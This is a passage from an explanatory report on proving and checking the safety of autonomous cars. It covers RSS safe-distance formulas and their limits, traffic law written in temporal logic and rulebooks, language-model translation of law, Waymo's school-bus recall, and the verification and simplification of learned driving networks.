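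$$\textit{safe} \rightarrow [(\textit{control};\ \textit{motion})^*]\ x > 0,$$

which means that if the car starts in a safe state, then after any number of rounds of deciding and moving the gap is still positive. An early study used this approach to verify adaptive cruise control for many cars. Hasuo recommends KeYmaera X, a theorem prover built for such problems, as a tool for checking RSS rules. Crisafulli and colleagues prefer their own approach, partly because users of the KeYmaera system have to trust a larger body of software, and partly because they think it deals poorly with the rounding that occurs when a digital controller samples a continuous world.

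AI can now write machine-checked software proofs at scale, which reduces the effort of proof, but someone still has to supply the specification by deciding what counts as a safe gap.

### Getting somewhere as well as not crashing

Obeying the collision rules may not get a car where it needs to go. For example, a car in the left lane may need to stop at a marked place on the shoulder, two lanes over. If it brakes whenever another vehicle comes too close, it may avoid collisions but still miss its stop.

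Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, extend the rules to guarantee that the car reaches a goal as well as staying safe. They split the pull-over manoeuvre into smaller ones, such as changing to the middle lane, changing to the shoulder and stopping, each with its own goal and proper response. Then they work backwards. To stop at the right place, the car must reach the shoulder at a speed and position from which it can still brake in time. That requirement becomes the goal of the lane change before it, and so on back to the start. The result is a condition that the car can check before it begins. In their experiments with a safety architecture, the rules achieved both aims. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) models the same scenario with a different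 formal method.

Junctions are harder because the paths of several vehicles cross. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presents what it describes as the first formal framework for proving control strategies safe at junctions. The framework includes an algorithm that automatically finds a sufficient condition for safety. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) add a logic for proving the safety of designs with fallbacks, where a car that can no longer meet its first goal switches to a more modest one.

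Each of these proofs covers one kind of scenario, and there are many kinds. Hasuo accepts that a complete list of rules would take an enormous effort, but argues that a partial list is still worth having. In a simplex architecture, the rules protect the car in the scenarios they cover, and elsewhere the car relies on the advanced controller alone. This is sensible engineering, but it does not prove that the car is safe in every scenario.

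### Who sets the numbers

The parameters $\rho$ and $b_{\min}$ mostly describe the car itself, though definitions of $b_{\min}$ differ. Hasuo describes it as the hardest comfortable braking, while others describe it as the least braking the car is capable of. The parameter $b_{\max}$, by contrast, is an assumption about another car.

Suppose an autopilot assumes that the car in front will brake at no more than 8 m/s² and follows at 56.5 metres, but that car brakes at 10 m/s². If the rear car brakes at only its required 4 m/s², it will hit the other at about 23 km/h, even though it followed the distance rule. RSS also requires a driver to avoid a crash where possible without causing another, so a car able to brake harder should do so. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high value of $b_{\max}$ covers more of what might happen but makes the car very defensive, and that an infinite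 value would require it to treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still. They want regulators to choose the values.

IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, has gone part of the way. Its standard IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, sets out a minimum list of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider. For a car following another, IEEE (2022) gives the assumption as

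$$\beta_{\text{lon}}(t) \le \beta_{\text{lon}}^{\max},$$

so that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than some maximum. The list has the symbol but not its value. The overview could point to only two precedents in regulation. A German rule allows developers to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations rule on automated lane keeping treats any demand for braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency.

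In a May 2026 status report, IEEE (2026) announced an amendment to the standard, 2846a, that covers more scenarios and kinds of road user. A companion document, IEEE 3321, gives practical guidance on applying the assumptions. The working group had eight voting companies, including Waymo, Nvidia and Zoox but not Mobileye, and planned to take proposals for new projects at a workshop in July. According to IEEE's *WG* page, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

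In *Implementing the RSS Model*, Mobileye applies its definitions to pre-crash scenarios from NHTSA to try to show that the definitions match ordinary judgements of blame. The company believes that vehicles built to these definitions would be responsible for accidents at a thousandth of the human rate. That figure is hard to assess because it counts only accidents for which the vehicle is responsible, and RSS itself defines responsibility. Changing $b_{\max}$ would change whether some crashes count.

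### Ice, hills and better brakes

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how well the formula holds up in real-world conditions. Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time and funded the research, so the paper is not a hostile critique.

Koopman and colleagues found a case where the formula gives too short a distance. Step 1 of the proof requires that the front car can brake harder than the rear one. If instead the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4, with both again travelling at 20 m/s, the formula gives a safe distance of 1.25 metres, because the rear car needs less room to stop. But the gap closes by 3 metres during the one-second response time, and by another 4.5 before the rear car has slowed to the speed of the front car. In the calculation, the rear car passes through the front car and then ends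 up behind it again. Koopman and colleagues add a second condition, which gives the correct distance of 7.5 metres.

Friction is a bigger problem. If ice limits both cars in the example to 1 m/s² of braking or acceleration, the safe distance is only 41 metres, since neither can stop quickly. If only the rear car is on ice, it is 216 metres. The important factor is the difference in grip between the cars, which can change within a lane. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car braking on a cleared tyre track while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice. Bends matter as well as slopes, because tyres that are turning the car have less grip left for slowing it. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate safe distances from 1.4 metres, when the rear car has excellent brakes and the front car can hardly slow down, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice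 and the front car is on a good surface.

No driver would accept a 727-metre gap on a dry summer day. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into small regions, such as flat dry motorway at about 55 mph, or hills with patches of ice. The parameters have firm limits within each region, so engineers can prove a safe distance for it. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right region. The car might switch to a more cautious region before a bridge in near-freezing weather, or when a ball rolls into the street. This approach organises the problem well and makes the guesswork visible, but it doesn't remove it. Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of switching between regions to future work.

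### What the sensors miss

Errors of a known size are easy to deal with. If the measured gap may be 2 metres too long and the front car's speed 0.5 m/s too high, the autopilot can calculate with the worst values and keep about 60 metres instead of 56.5. This does not work for an object that the sensors never detect, because the autopilot does not calculate a safe distance to it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address sensing errors with redundancy, requiring that at least two independent subsystems be able to detect any one object. They argue that this reduces the data needed to validate sensing to about 100,000 hours of driving, far less than testing the whole car by mileage would need. If each of two subsystems failed dangerously in one hour out of 100,000, and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But heavy rain can blind a camera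 and weaken a lidar at the same moment, and every such common cause makes joint failure more likely. Koopman and colleagues add that there is always some chance, however small, of a run of bad readings long enough to cause a crash. For a car on the road, the theorem's guarantee is therefore conditional, and the chance that its conditions fail has to be measured.

### How cautious the rule is

A gap of 56.5 metres at 20 m/s is 2.8 seconds of driving, more than the two seconds that drivers learn to keep. Much of this distance comes from the chosen response time. Crisafulli and colleagues calculated distances with different parameters, including braking of at least 5.8 m/s². At 110 km/h, a car with a human response time of one second needs 90 metres, compared with 61 metres under the two-second rule. A response time of 0.03 seconds reduces this to 40 metres, which is too optimistic for a real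 car because hydraulic brakes take longer to act, but even 0.3 seconds gives 53 metres. An automated car with quick reactions and good brakes can therefore satisfy RSS and still follow more closely than drivers are taught to. Hasuo also mentions an extension that lets the car swerve as well as brake, which shortens the distance further.

The caution RSS requires is still a drawback when merging. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the idea that a careful driver never makes anyone else slow down, because a car that drove like that would block traffic. RSS lets a car pull in front of another as long as the car behind has a safe distance in which to react. In the yield-sign example, with the van approaching at 80 km/h and the parameters of the first example, Apollo reaches the main road at 9.2 m/s, and the van must then be at least 91 metres behind it. The van covers 64 metres in the meantime,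 so it has to be 155 metres, or seven seconds, from the merge point when Apollo decides to go. This is longer than the 124 metres calculated earlier, which allowed the van's driver no time to react.

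## Writing traffic law as rules a machine can check

The RSS formula gives a following distance in metres, but traffic law seldom does. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that many countries have ratified, requires a driver to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead to avoid a collision if it suddenly slows down or stops. A judge can apply that phrase to a particular crash, but an oracle, the procedure that passes or fails a test run, has only positions, speeds and times. It can detect a collision by checking whether two outlines overlap, but to decide whether a car followed too closely or overtook unlawfully, it needs a specification that translates the law into conditions on those numbers.

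In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi and Althoff wrote five of the convention's motorway rules in the language of the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. They wanted to settle liability, reasoning that nobody could blame a car for a collision if it provably obeyed every rule. For the distance rule, they assumed that both cars brake at the same moment and equally hard, and required some gap to remain once both have stopped. If the cars have the same speed, any gap satisfies this rule, so a car one metre behind another passes when both are travelling at 20 m/s.

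They acknowledge that they left out reaction time to keep the formula simple. With a reaction time of one second, the sufficient distance at 20 m/s becomes 20 metres, and with the RSS parameters used earlier it is 56.5 metres. All three distances, including the one without reaction time, come from exact readings of the same phrase, and the convention does not specify which is right.

### An overtaking rule in temporal logic

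Overtaking is harder to formalise because the rule covers a sequence of events. In his thesis, Rizaldi works from section 5(4) of the German road traffic regulations. Under this section, a driver who overtakes must not endanger anyone coming up from behind when moving left, must leave enough room at the side, must return to the right lane "as soon as possible", and must not obstruct the vehicle just overtaken.

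He writes these demands in linear temporal logic, or LTL. Its building blocks are atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the car is on the lane divider". Ordinary connectives ("and", "or", "not", "if ... then") combine them, and temporal operators add the timing: $G$ for "always", $F$ for "eventually" and $U$ for "until". Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, give the example

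$$G\big(\textit{pedestrian-on-road} \rightarrow (\textit{slow-down}\ U\ \textit{pedestrian-on-pavement})\big),$$

which means that whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until the pedestrian reaches the pavement.

Rizaldi's version of the overtaking rule has three formulas:

$$\begin{aligned}
\Phi_1 &= G(\textit{begin-overtaking} \rightarrow \textit{safe-rear})\\
\Phi_2 &= G(\textit{merging} \leftrightarrow \textit{safe-to-return})\\
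\Phi_3 &= G(\textit{finish-overtaking} \rightarrow \textit{safe-rear})
\end{aligned}$$

The first and third require a safe distance to the vehicles behind while the car moves out and while it moves back, respectively. In both, "endanger" and "obstruct" are taken to mean "leave less than a safe distance". The second defines "as soon as possible" by requiring the car to start returning exactly when there is a safe distance to the vehicle it has overtaken. None of the three includes the requirement for room at the side, although legal experts had put the necessary clearance at one metre.

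The propositions still have to be defined in terms of the car's position. Rizaldi represents the car as a rectangle and finds four moments: $t_1$, when it first touches the lane divider; $t_2$, when it is wholly in the left lane; $t_3$, when it touches the divider again; and $t_4$, when it is wholly back in the right lane. The proposition *begin-overtaking* is true from $t_1$ to $t_2$, *finish-overtaking* from $t_3$ to $t_4$, and *merging* at $t_3$. Because a trajectory gives the car's position only at intervals, the car could touch the divider between two samples and the data would not show it. Rizaldi therefore enlarges each rectangle to cover every place the car could have been between samples.

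### The verdict on one manoeuvre

Rizaldi tested the formulas on a trajectory from a motion planner, though the same program could check a recorded drive. The car travels at 16.7 m/s (60 km/h). A second car, in the left lane, travels at the same speed with its centre 25 metres further back. A third car is 19 metres ahead in the right lane, travelling at 11.1 m/s. Every car is 5 metres long, can brake at 8 m/s² and reacts within a second. The program found $t_1$ at 0.8 seconds, $t_2$ at 1.8, $t_3$ at 7.3 and $t_4$ at 8.4. It reported that the car had obeyed the first and third formulas and broken the second.

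A reader can check most of the verdict by hand from these figures. The gap to the car behind is 20 metres. A driver who reacts in one second and can brake as hard as the car ahead needs 16.7 metres, so the car moves out lawfully. With an assumed reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that driver would need 25 metres and the manoeuvre would be a violation.

If the slower car holds its speed, the overtaking car is a safe distance from it after about 4.5 seconds. The overtaking car starts to return only at 7.3 seconds, so it breaks the second formula. Returning sooner would also have broken the formula, because the double arrow requires *merging* to be true whenever *safe-to-return* is true. *Merging* is true for only an instant, but the distance remains safe afterwards.

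Rizaldi replaced the double arrow with a single one, $G(\textit{merging} \rightarrow \textit{safe-to-return})$, and the trajectory passed. The weaker formula forbids returning too early, but it no longer requires the car to return at all. A car that stayed in the left lane for an hour would satisfy it. One way to restore the demand is metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators:

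$$G\big(\textit{overtaking} \wedge \textit{safe-to-return} \rightarrow F_{[0,3]}\ \textit{finish-overtaking}\big).$$

This gives the car three seconds to start returning once it is safe. The planned trajectory takes about 2.8 seconds, so it passes, but it would fail with a two-second limit. The regulations do not contain either limit.

Signal temporal logic, which Mehdipour and colleagues found to be the most popular choice for rules of the road, also measures how well a trajectory satisfies a formula. For the move into the left lane, the margin is 20 − 16.7 = 3.3 metres. Testers can use such margins to search for the scenes in which a car comes closest to breaking a rule, and assessors can use them to tell small violations from large ones.

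### Vague terms and exceptions

Researchers leave out some legal terms because they are too hard to formalise. The Vienna Convention requires drivers to adapt their speed to the road and the weather, including visibility. Rizaldi and Althoff check only the posted limit, so a car doing 100 km/h in thick fog passes if the limit is 100. The convention also permits braking only for "safety reasons" and requires brake lights, but their formula checks only the lights. They say that "safety reasons" and adapting speed to conditions are difficult to make concrete, but a user who sees only the word "compliant" might not realise how much of the law the check leaves out.

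Exceptions are easy to formalize incorrectly even when their meaning is clear. The convention tells drivers to keep to the rightmost lane except when overtaking, and exempts priority vehicles such as ambulances. In the paper's formula, the duty to keep right applies if the car is not a priority vehicle *or* is not overtaking. This condition is always true for an ordinary car, because it is not a priority vehicle, so the formula forbids it to overtake. The accompanying text makes clear that the *or* should be *and*. A theorem prover would not detect the mistake, because the formula is well formed. Running the formula on one lawful overtaking manoeuvre would have exposed it, which is a good reason to test formal rules on examples with known answers.

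The exemption for priority vehicles also required a legal judgement. The convention frees these vehicles from every traffic rule except the duty to avoid damage. Rizaldi and Althoff exempted them only from the duty to keep right, reasoning that an ambulance without a safe following distance might cause a collision. This reading is sensible but narrower than the text, and they left consulting legal experts to future work.

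A single road marking can require many such judgements. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) collects 20 rules that German courts have derived from the sign for a solid white line. A driver may cross the line if it marks the edge of the carriageway, but may not cross a centre line to turn left into a driveway. Properly stowed cargo may stick out over the line if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right, provided it does not endanger oncoming traffic. One rule allows a driver to cross the line in "exceptional cases" and gives no further detail.

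### Ranking rules that conflict

If a lorry breaks down in an autonomous car's lane, and the next lane is empty but separated by a solid line, the car can wait and perhaps block traffic for hours, or break the rule by crossing the line. *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (Salem, Haber and colleagues, 2022) treats crossing the line as a design decision. Developers might justify it under the German legal provision on necessity, and a court may later decide whether they were right. Salem's group therefore wants developers to record the reasoning behind each rule, so that they can defend it and revise it after a ruling.

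A rulebook makes such decisions explicit by ranking the rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed the idea at the self-driving company nuTonomy, which by their account used it in its cars. Each rule $r$ is a function that gives every possible outcome $x$ a score $r(x)$, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ breaks more severely, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ breaks less severely:

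$$r(x) > r(y)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{there is an } r' \text{ ranked above } r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

One of their examples fits the broken-down lorry. The car has four possible paths, from the shortest (a) to the longest (d).

| Path | Blocked | Crosses the line | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: carry on in the lane | Yes | No | Yes |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
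| c: cross the line | No | Yes | No |
| d: cross the line and swing wider | No | Yes | No |

The rule against being blocked ranks highest and the rule favouring short paths lowest. The rules on the line and on clearance lie between them, with neither above the other. This makes path a the worst, and c better than d because c is shorter. The rulebook does not rank b against c, so the developer may choose either. The car squeezes past within its lane if the developer ranks the line above clearance, and crosses the line if the developer ranks clearance higher.

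Following this ranking would break German law in a similar scene. One of the court rules that Zin and colleagues collected forbids crossing a solid line to pass a car that is waiting to turn left because of oncoming traffic. That car blocks the lane just as the lorry does, so a rulebook that ranks "blocked" above the solid line would have the ego vehicle cross the line to pass it. Developers could redefine "blocked" to exclude vehicles that will soon move, but the autopilot would then have to distinguish a car waiting to turn from one that has broken down.

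Adding the court's rule at the top of the rulebook might reverse preferences already in the rulebook. Censi and colleagues prove that developers can add a rule at the bottom, or settle the order of two unranked rules, without reversing any preferences, but this is not guaranteed for a rule added higher up. They suggest writing one international rulebook and refining it for each country. This works better where local law fills gaps than where it creates exceptions to important rules.

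The ranking can also involve a moral choice. In another example, the car must either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Censi and colleagues rank collisions that are the car's fault as worse than collisions caused by others, so the car stays in its lane. A rulebook that gave priority to reducing total harm to people could lead to a different choice in some crashes. Censi and colleagues think national regulation, based on public debate, should ideally set such priorities.

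An oracle can also use a rulebook. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a method that fails a trajectory only if the car had an alternative that broke only lower-ranked rules. A trajectory that crosses a solid line to avoid a collision therefore passes the test unless the car could have stopped in time. Determining which alternatives were available requires the car's actuation functions.

### Translating the law with language models

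Writing these rules by hand is slow, and laws differ between countries and change over time, so researchers have tried to automate the work with large language models. An early system, TR2MTL, translated German and Vienna Convention rules into metric temporal logic. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reports that TR2MTL was right 72.91 per cent of the time with GPT-4.

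Zin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to translate their 20 solid-line rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. In the new method, a single prompt guided the model through four steps: identifying who may or may not do what, describing the traffic scene implicit in the rule, mapping the result to logic, and writing the program. Two simpler methods gave the model 19 worked examples. People then judged whether each program ran and kept the rule's meaning.

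| Method | Correct translations |
|---|---|
| Four-step prompt | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Examples in ordinary English | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Examples in simplified, structured English | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The four-step prompt got four rules right that the ordinary-English method got wrong, and the reverse happened for one rule. With so few rules, that difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.1 is also well behind the best models of late 2026, so 75 per cent is a poor guide to what a language model can now achieve.

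For a lane marked "straight ahead or left", one program wrongly required the lane to be for both at once. All three methods failed on a rule against starting to overtake where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. Prolog has no built-in operators for time, so the model tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a fixed prohibition. Where a rule required a safe distance, the model often wrote a condition named "safe distance" with no number attached. A stronger model would probably not confuse "and" with "or", but someone would still have to choose the safe distance, because the law does not give a number.

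In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) worked on a different part of the problem, finding which laws apply to a given scene. They split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions, built a tree of 227 scene features, such as "T-intersection", and had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, match provisions to features. Without extra training, the model found 96 per cent of the correct matches, but only one in five of the matches it proposed was right. For example, it often added "intersection" to a provision that mentioned traffic lights, even where the law did not. After the team trained a short set of numerical cues for each feature, the model still found 95 per cent of the correct matches, and 76 per cent of the matches it proposed were right.

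They then had the model derive what a car must and must not do in 896 combinations of features. They scored its answers from 0 to 1 by how many words they shared with an expert's answers. The model scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, about twice the best scores of the other methods they tried. A high score does not guarantee the right rule, because "stop before the line" and "stop after the line" share most of their words.

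The team also used its rules to monitor 20 driving systems from research institutions at a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads among simulated traffic, in 15 scenarios the team had designed to provoke violations. Seventeen of the 20 crossed lane markings illegally, for instance by changing lanes over a solid white line. More than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians on crossings. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings. The rates would be lower in ordinary traffic, but the results show that automatic checks can find violations without any information about a system's internal workings. Jian and colleagues suspect that many of these systems represent an ambulance only as a box to avoid, with no record of its right of way.

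### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The rule has exceptions (many states exempt oncoming traffic on a divided road), but its core is easy to formalise:

$$G(\textit{bus-signals-on} \rightarrow \neg\,\textit{pass-bus}).$$

Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly broke this rule. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025. It covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). The company said it had already finished installing corrected software on 17 November.

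The violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to the regulator, most of the incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding. The number of incidents does not show that the new software made no difference, because it also depends on how far the cars drove and how carefully schools looked for violations. Waymo says that it has received no citation over a school bus since March 2026, but it is an interested party, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

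Reuters describes the original defect as one that could cause a car to pass a bus "after initially slowing or stopping". A car that stopped and then drove on would satisfy a test that checked only whether it stopped at some point, $F\,\textit{stop}$. It would violate the formula above, because the duty to stop lasts as long as the signals are on. The clear specification made the violations easy to recognise on video, but outsiders do not know which checks Waymo used, or whether the later incidents came from perception, the decision function or somewhere else.

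Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A safety record based only on crashes would therefore not have shown the problem.

### Can anyone write down good driving?

Many researchers doubt that a complete code of good driving is possible. Mehdipour and colleagues count informal rules and cultural expectations among the rules of the road, and find no consensus on how far autonomous vehicles should follow them. Salem and colleagues add that open traffic produces an unlimited number of scenarios, so any list of rules for particular scenarios will be incomplete. Zin and colleagues point out that legislators also leave some gaps in the law deliberately, using phrases such as "due care" so that courts can adapt them to cases nobody foresaw. Replacing such a phrase with a number would remove that flexibility, and a car built to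 satisfy the number might drive badly in situations the number doesn't suit.

This is a strong argument against treating a set of formulas as a definition of good driving, but a weaker one against using them to detect bad driving. A monitor can detect a car passing a school bus without a formal definition of courtesy at junctions, because each rule needs to be reliable only for the violations it covers. If the rules omit an exception, however, the monitor raises false alarms, as the BMW verifier did in Munich when its model lacked some right-of-way rules. The monitor also misses poor driving if the rules omit a duty. For example, a car that stays behind a tractor for its whole journey and never overtakes satisfies all three of Rizaldi's formulas.

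## Learned driving policies and what can be established about them

Rizaldi's overtaking formulas can be used to check any trajectory, whatever produced it. In the driving systems that companies deployed or announced in 2025 and 2026, the trajectory mostly comes from a trained neural network. If a car driven by such a network stays behind a tractor for its whole journey, an engineer can't look up a written rule that explains why.

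### How four companies' systems decide

Tesla's cars rely on cameras, and the owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes a computer that runs the camera input through neural networks and makes the driving decisions while a human driver supervises. Tesla began releasing version 15 on 21 November 2026. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the release notes, according to which the new version upgrades "every part of the end-to-end driving network". Its new vision encoder (the part that turns images into an internal representation) was trained on millions of internet videos. The whole network has grown from about 1 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) to about 10 billion. That figure comes from Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, as reported in *特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15，马斯克称实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026) by the Chinese car-news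 agency 网通社.

Wayve, a British company that sells its software to carmakers, also trains one large network for the entire driving task. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reports that the network receives tens of millions of numbers as input ten times a second.

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the three learned parts of Waymo's driving system. A sensor fusion encoder reacts quickly, combining camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes more slowly. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this model can prompt the car to turn around. A world decoder takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. Waymo first trains models too large to run in a car, then trains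 smaller ones to imitate them. A separate validation layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it.

NVIDIA supplies chips and software to other companies. Its Alpamayo models output their reasoning as text along with a planned path. NVIDIA also offers Halos, a safety system meant to be built around such networks.

These designs differ less than their makers' marketing suggests. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes a training method, which can be applied to three parts as well as to one. Because Waymo trains its parts this way, the encoder passes on both a list of objects and long rows of numbers, whose format no engineer chose and whose meaning emerged in training. The article also found a hint of modularity at Wayve, whose own diagram includes a "safety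 expert sub-system".

### Why companies stopped writing the rules

Hand-written driving rules leave gaps, and engineers tend to fill each gap with another rule. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview with Wayve's chief executive Alex Kendall, describes most self-driving software in 2017 as a huge body of hand-written code meant to cover every possible case, such as getting around double-parked cars. Some of what a good driver does is also hard to write as a rule. Teslarati reports Elluswamy's example of judging whether an animal on the road intends to cross or stay put. A person can usually tell, but would struggle to list the measurements that distinguish the two cases. A network can learn the difference from recordings without anyone having to define it.

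The other argument is that the interfaces between modules are hard to define. Elluswamy calls the boundary between perception, prediction and planning ill-defined in a post that *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* reproduces. Whoever designs the boundary has to decide in advance which facts about an object matter. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov, whose company is usually cast as the defender of modules, similarly told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. The Uber crash in Tempe supports this argument. Engineers had written the rule that discarded the woman's earlier positions, and training a network on the final outcome would have favored keeping them.

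These are good arguments, and they explain why even Waymo now describes the industry's early systems as "modular spaghetti", but they only concern competence. Removing a badly designed interface also removes a place where an engineer could have seen what went wrong, and a system that learns from human drivers picks up their habits, including rolling through stop signs. Simulated tests by Li and colleagues, at the edge of what the vehicles could handle, found accidents and traffic violations among both end-to-end and modular autopilots.

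### Why a network is hard to analyse

The rule "brake if the gap is shorter than the stopping distance" takes the gap as an input, but a camera-based network takes a grid of brightness values. No formula takes those values and returns "true" exactly when a pedestrian is in view. A property such as "the car slows whenever a pedestrian is on the road" therefore cannot be stated in terms of the network's input, which is a problem before any proof begins. The best working definition of "pedestrian" for images is another trained network, which is the kind of thing an assessor wants to check.

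Networks can also respond strongly to changes that a person would not notice. Take a single unit that adds up a million pixel values, each between 0 and 1, after multiplying each by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001. Raising or lowering every pixel by 0.01 at random changes the total by only about 0.01, because the effects mostly cancel. But if each pixel moves by the same 0.01 in the direction that its own weight favours, the total changes by

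$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 10.$$

The two altered images would look the same to a person. A real network has many layers, so its response is harder to calculate, but researchers have repeatedly found small, carefully chosen changes that alter a network's output. A tester who adds random noise to the images will probably miss them. As noted in the argument for explicit definitions, tests can replace proof only where behaviour between the tested cases is regular, and image networks are known to behave irregularly in places.

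### Proving a property of a very small network

Mathematical analysis can still establish some things about a network. Suppose a tiny one decides whether Apollo should cross at the yield sign where, at 10 m/s, an arriving car had to be at least 73 metres away. Its only input $x$ is the distance to the arriving car, in tens of metres. It has two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x-4), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x-6), \qquad y = 2h_1 - h_2 - 5.5.$$

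The car goes if $y$ is positive and otherwise waits. The property to prove is that it never goes when the arriving car is between 50 and 70 metres away, that is, when $x$ is between 5 and 7.

The quickest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lowest and a highest value through each layer. Over this range $h_1$ lies between 1 and 3, and $h_2$ between 0 and 1. The upper bound on the output is therefore $2\times 3 - 0 - 5.5 = 0.5$, which is positive, so the method cannot rule out that the car goes. But no single distance gives both $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 0$, because the first requires a distance of 70 metres and the second requires 60 metres or less.

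The remedy is to split the range at 60 metres, where $h_2$ switches on. Each half then has a simple formula:

| Distance | Formula for $y$ | Range of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 m | $2x - 13.5$ | −3.5 to −1.5 |
| 60 to 70 m | $x - 7.5$ | −1.5 to −0.5 |

The output is negative at every distance in the range, so the car always waits. Two short calculations establish this, even for distances that nobody would have thought to test.

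Each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases. A network with 300 such units could have about $10^{90}$ combinations, and although verification tools avoid checking most of them, the work grows fast. In a well-known 2017 result, researchers used a tool called Reluplex to prove properties of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision. Each network had five inputs, 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights, and some of the proofs took hours. Tesla's network has more than 700,000 times as many parameters. Later tools can handle image networks with millions of weights, but usually only to show that tiny changes to one particular image leave the output the same.

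The kind of input a network receives matters as much as its size. The aircraft networks received distances, angles and speeds, so "the other aircraft is close" could be expressed as a range of numbers. In driving, the comparable target would be a small planner or controller that receives measured gaps and speeds from a separate perception system. A proof about it could be as strong as the one above, but would still depend on the accuracy of those measurements.

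### Fitting a simpler policy

If the network is too large to analyse, an engineer can train a readable policy to copy it. This is usually a decision tree, a branching list of questions such as "is the van more than 75 metres away?". The network drives in a simulator while the engineer records each scene and the command it gives, and an algorithm fits the tree to those records. When the tree then drives, its small errors lead it into new scenes, so the engineer records the commands the network would have given there and fits the tree again.

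VIPER, a 2018 algorithm, improved this procedure by giving more weight to scenes where a wrong action would have the worst consequences. Its trees performed as well as the original networks at cart-pole, a standard balancing task, and at a version of the video game Pong. Its tree for a simpler game modelled on Pong was also proved never to lose. However, these trees tested quantities such as positions and speeds. A tree that tested individual pixels would be no more readable than the network.

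The copy only approximates the decision function. Suppose a tree agrees with a driving network on 99 per cent of decisions, and the network decides ten times a second. The two would then disagree about once every ten seconds, and a proof that the tree always gives way would not cover those moments. To benefit from the proof, the developer has to give up whatever the network did better and let the tree drive, as VIPER's developers did with theirs.

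A policy graph is a looser copy of a driving policy. It sorts recorded scenes into a few categories described in words, such as "van near, car slowing", and counts how often the car moved from one category to another. If a graph shows that the car waited in 190 of 200 approaches with a van nearby, an assessor can predict fairly well what it will do in similar traffic, but the graph doesn't explain why the car didn't wait in the other ten.

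### Concepts that determine the action

Motional, a robotaxi company, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took a different approach by changing the network so that part of it becomes readable. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how their Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, works. A learned planner can be written as $d(e(z))$, where the early layers $e$ summarise the scene and the last stage $d$ chooses a trajectory. CW-Net inserts a classifier $c$ between them:

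$$\pi'(z) = d'\big(c(e(z))\big).$$

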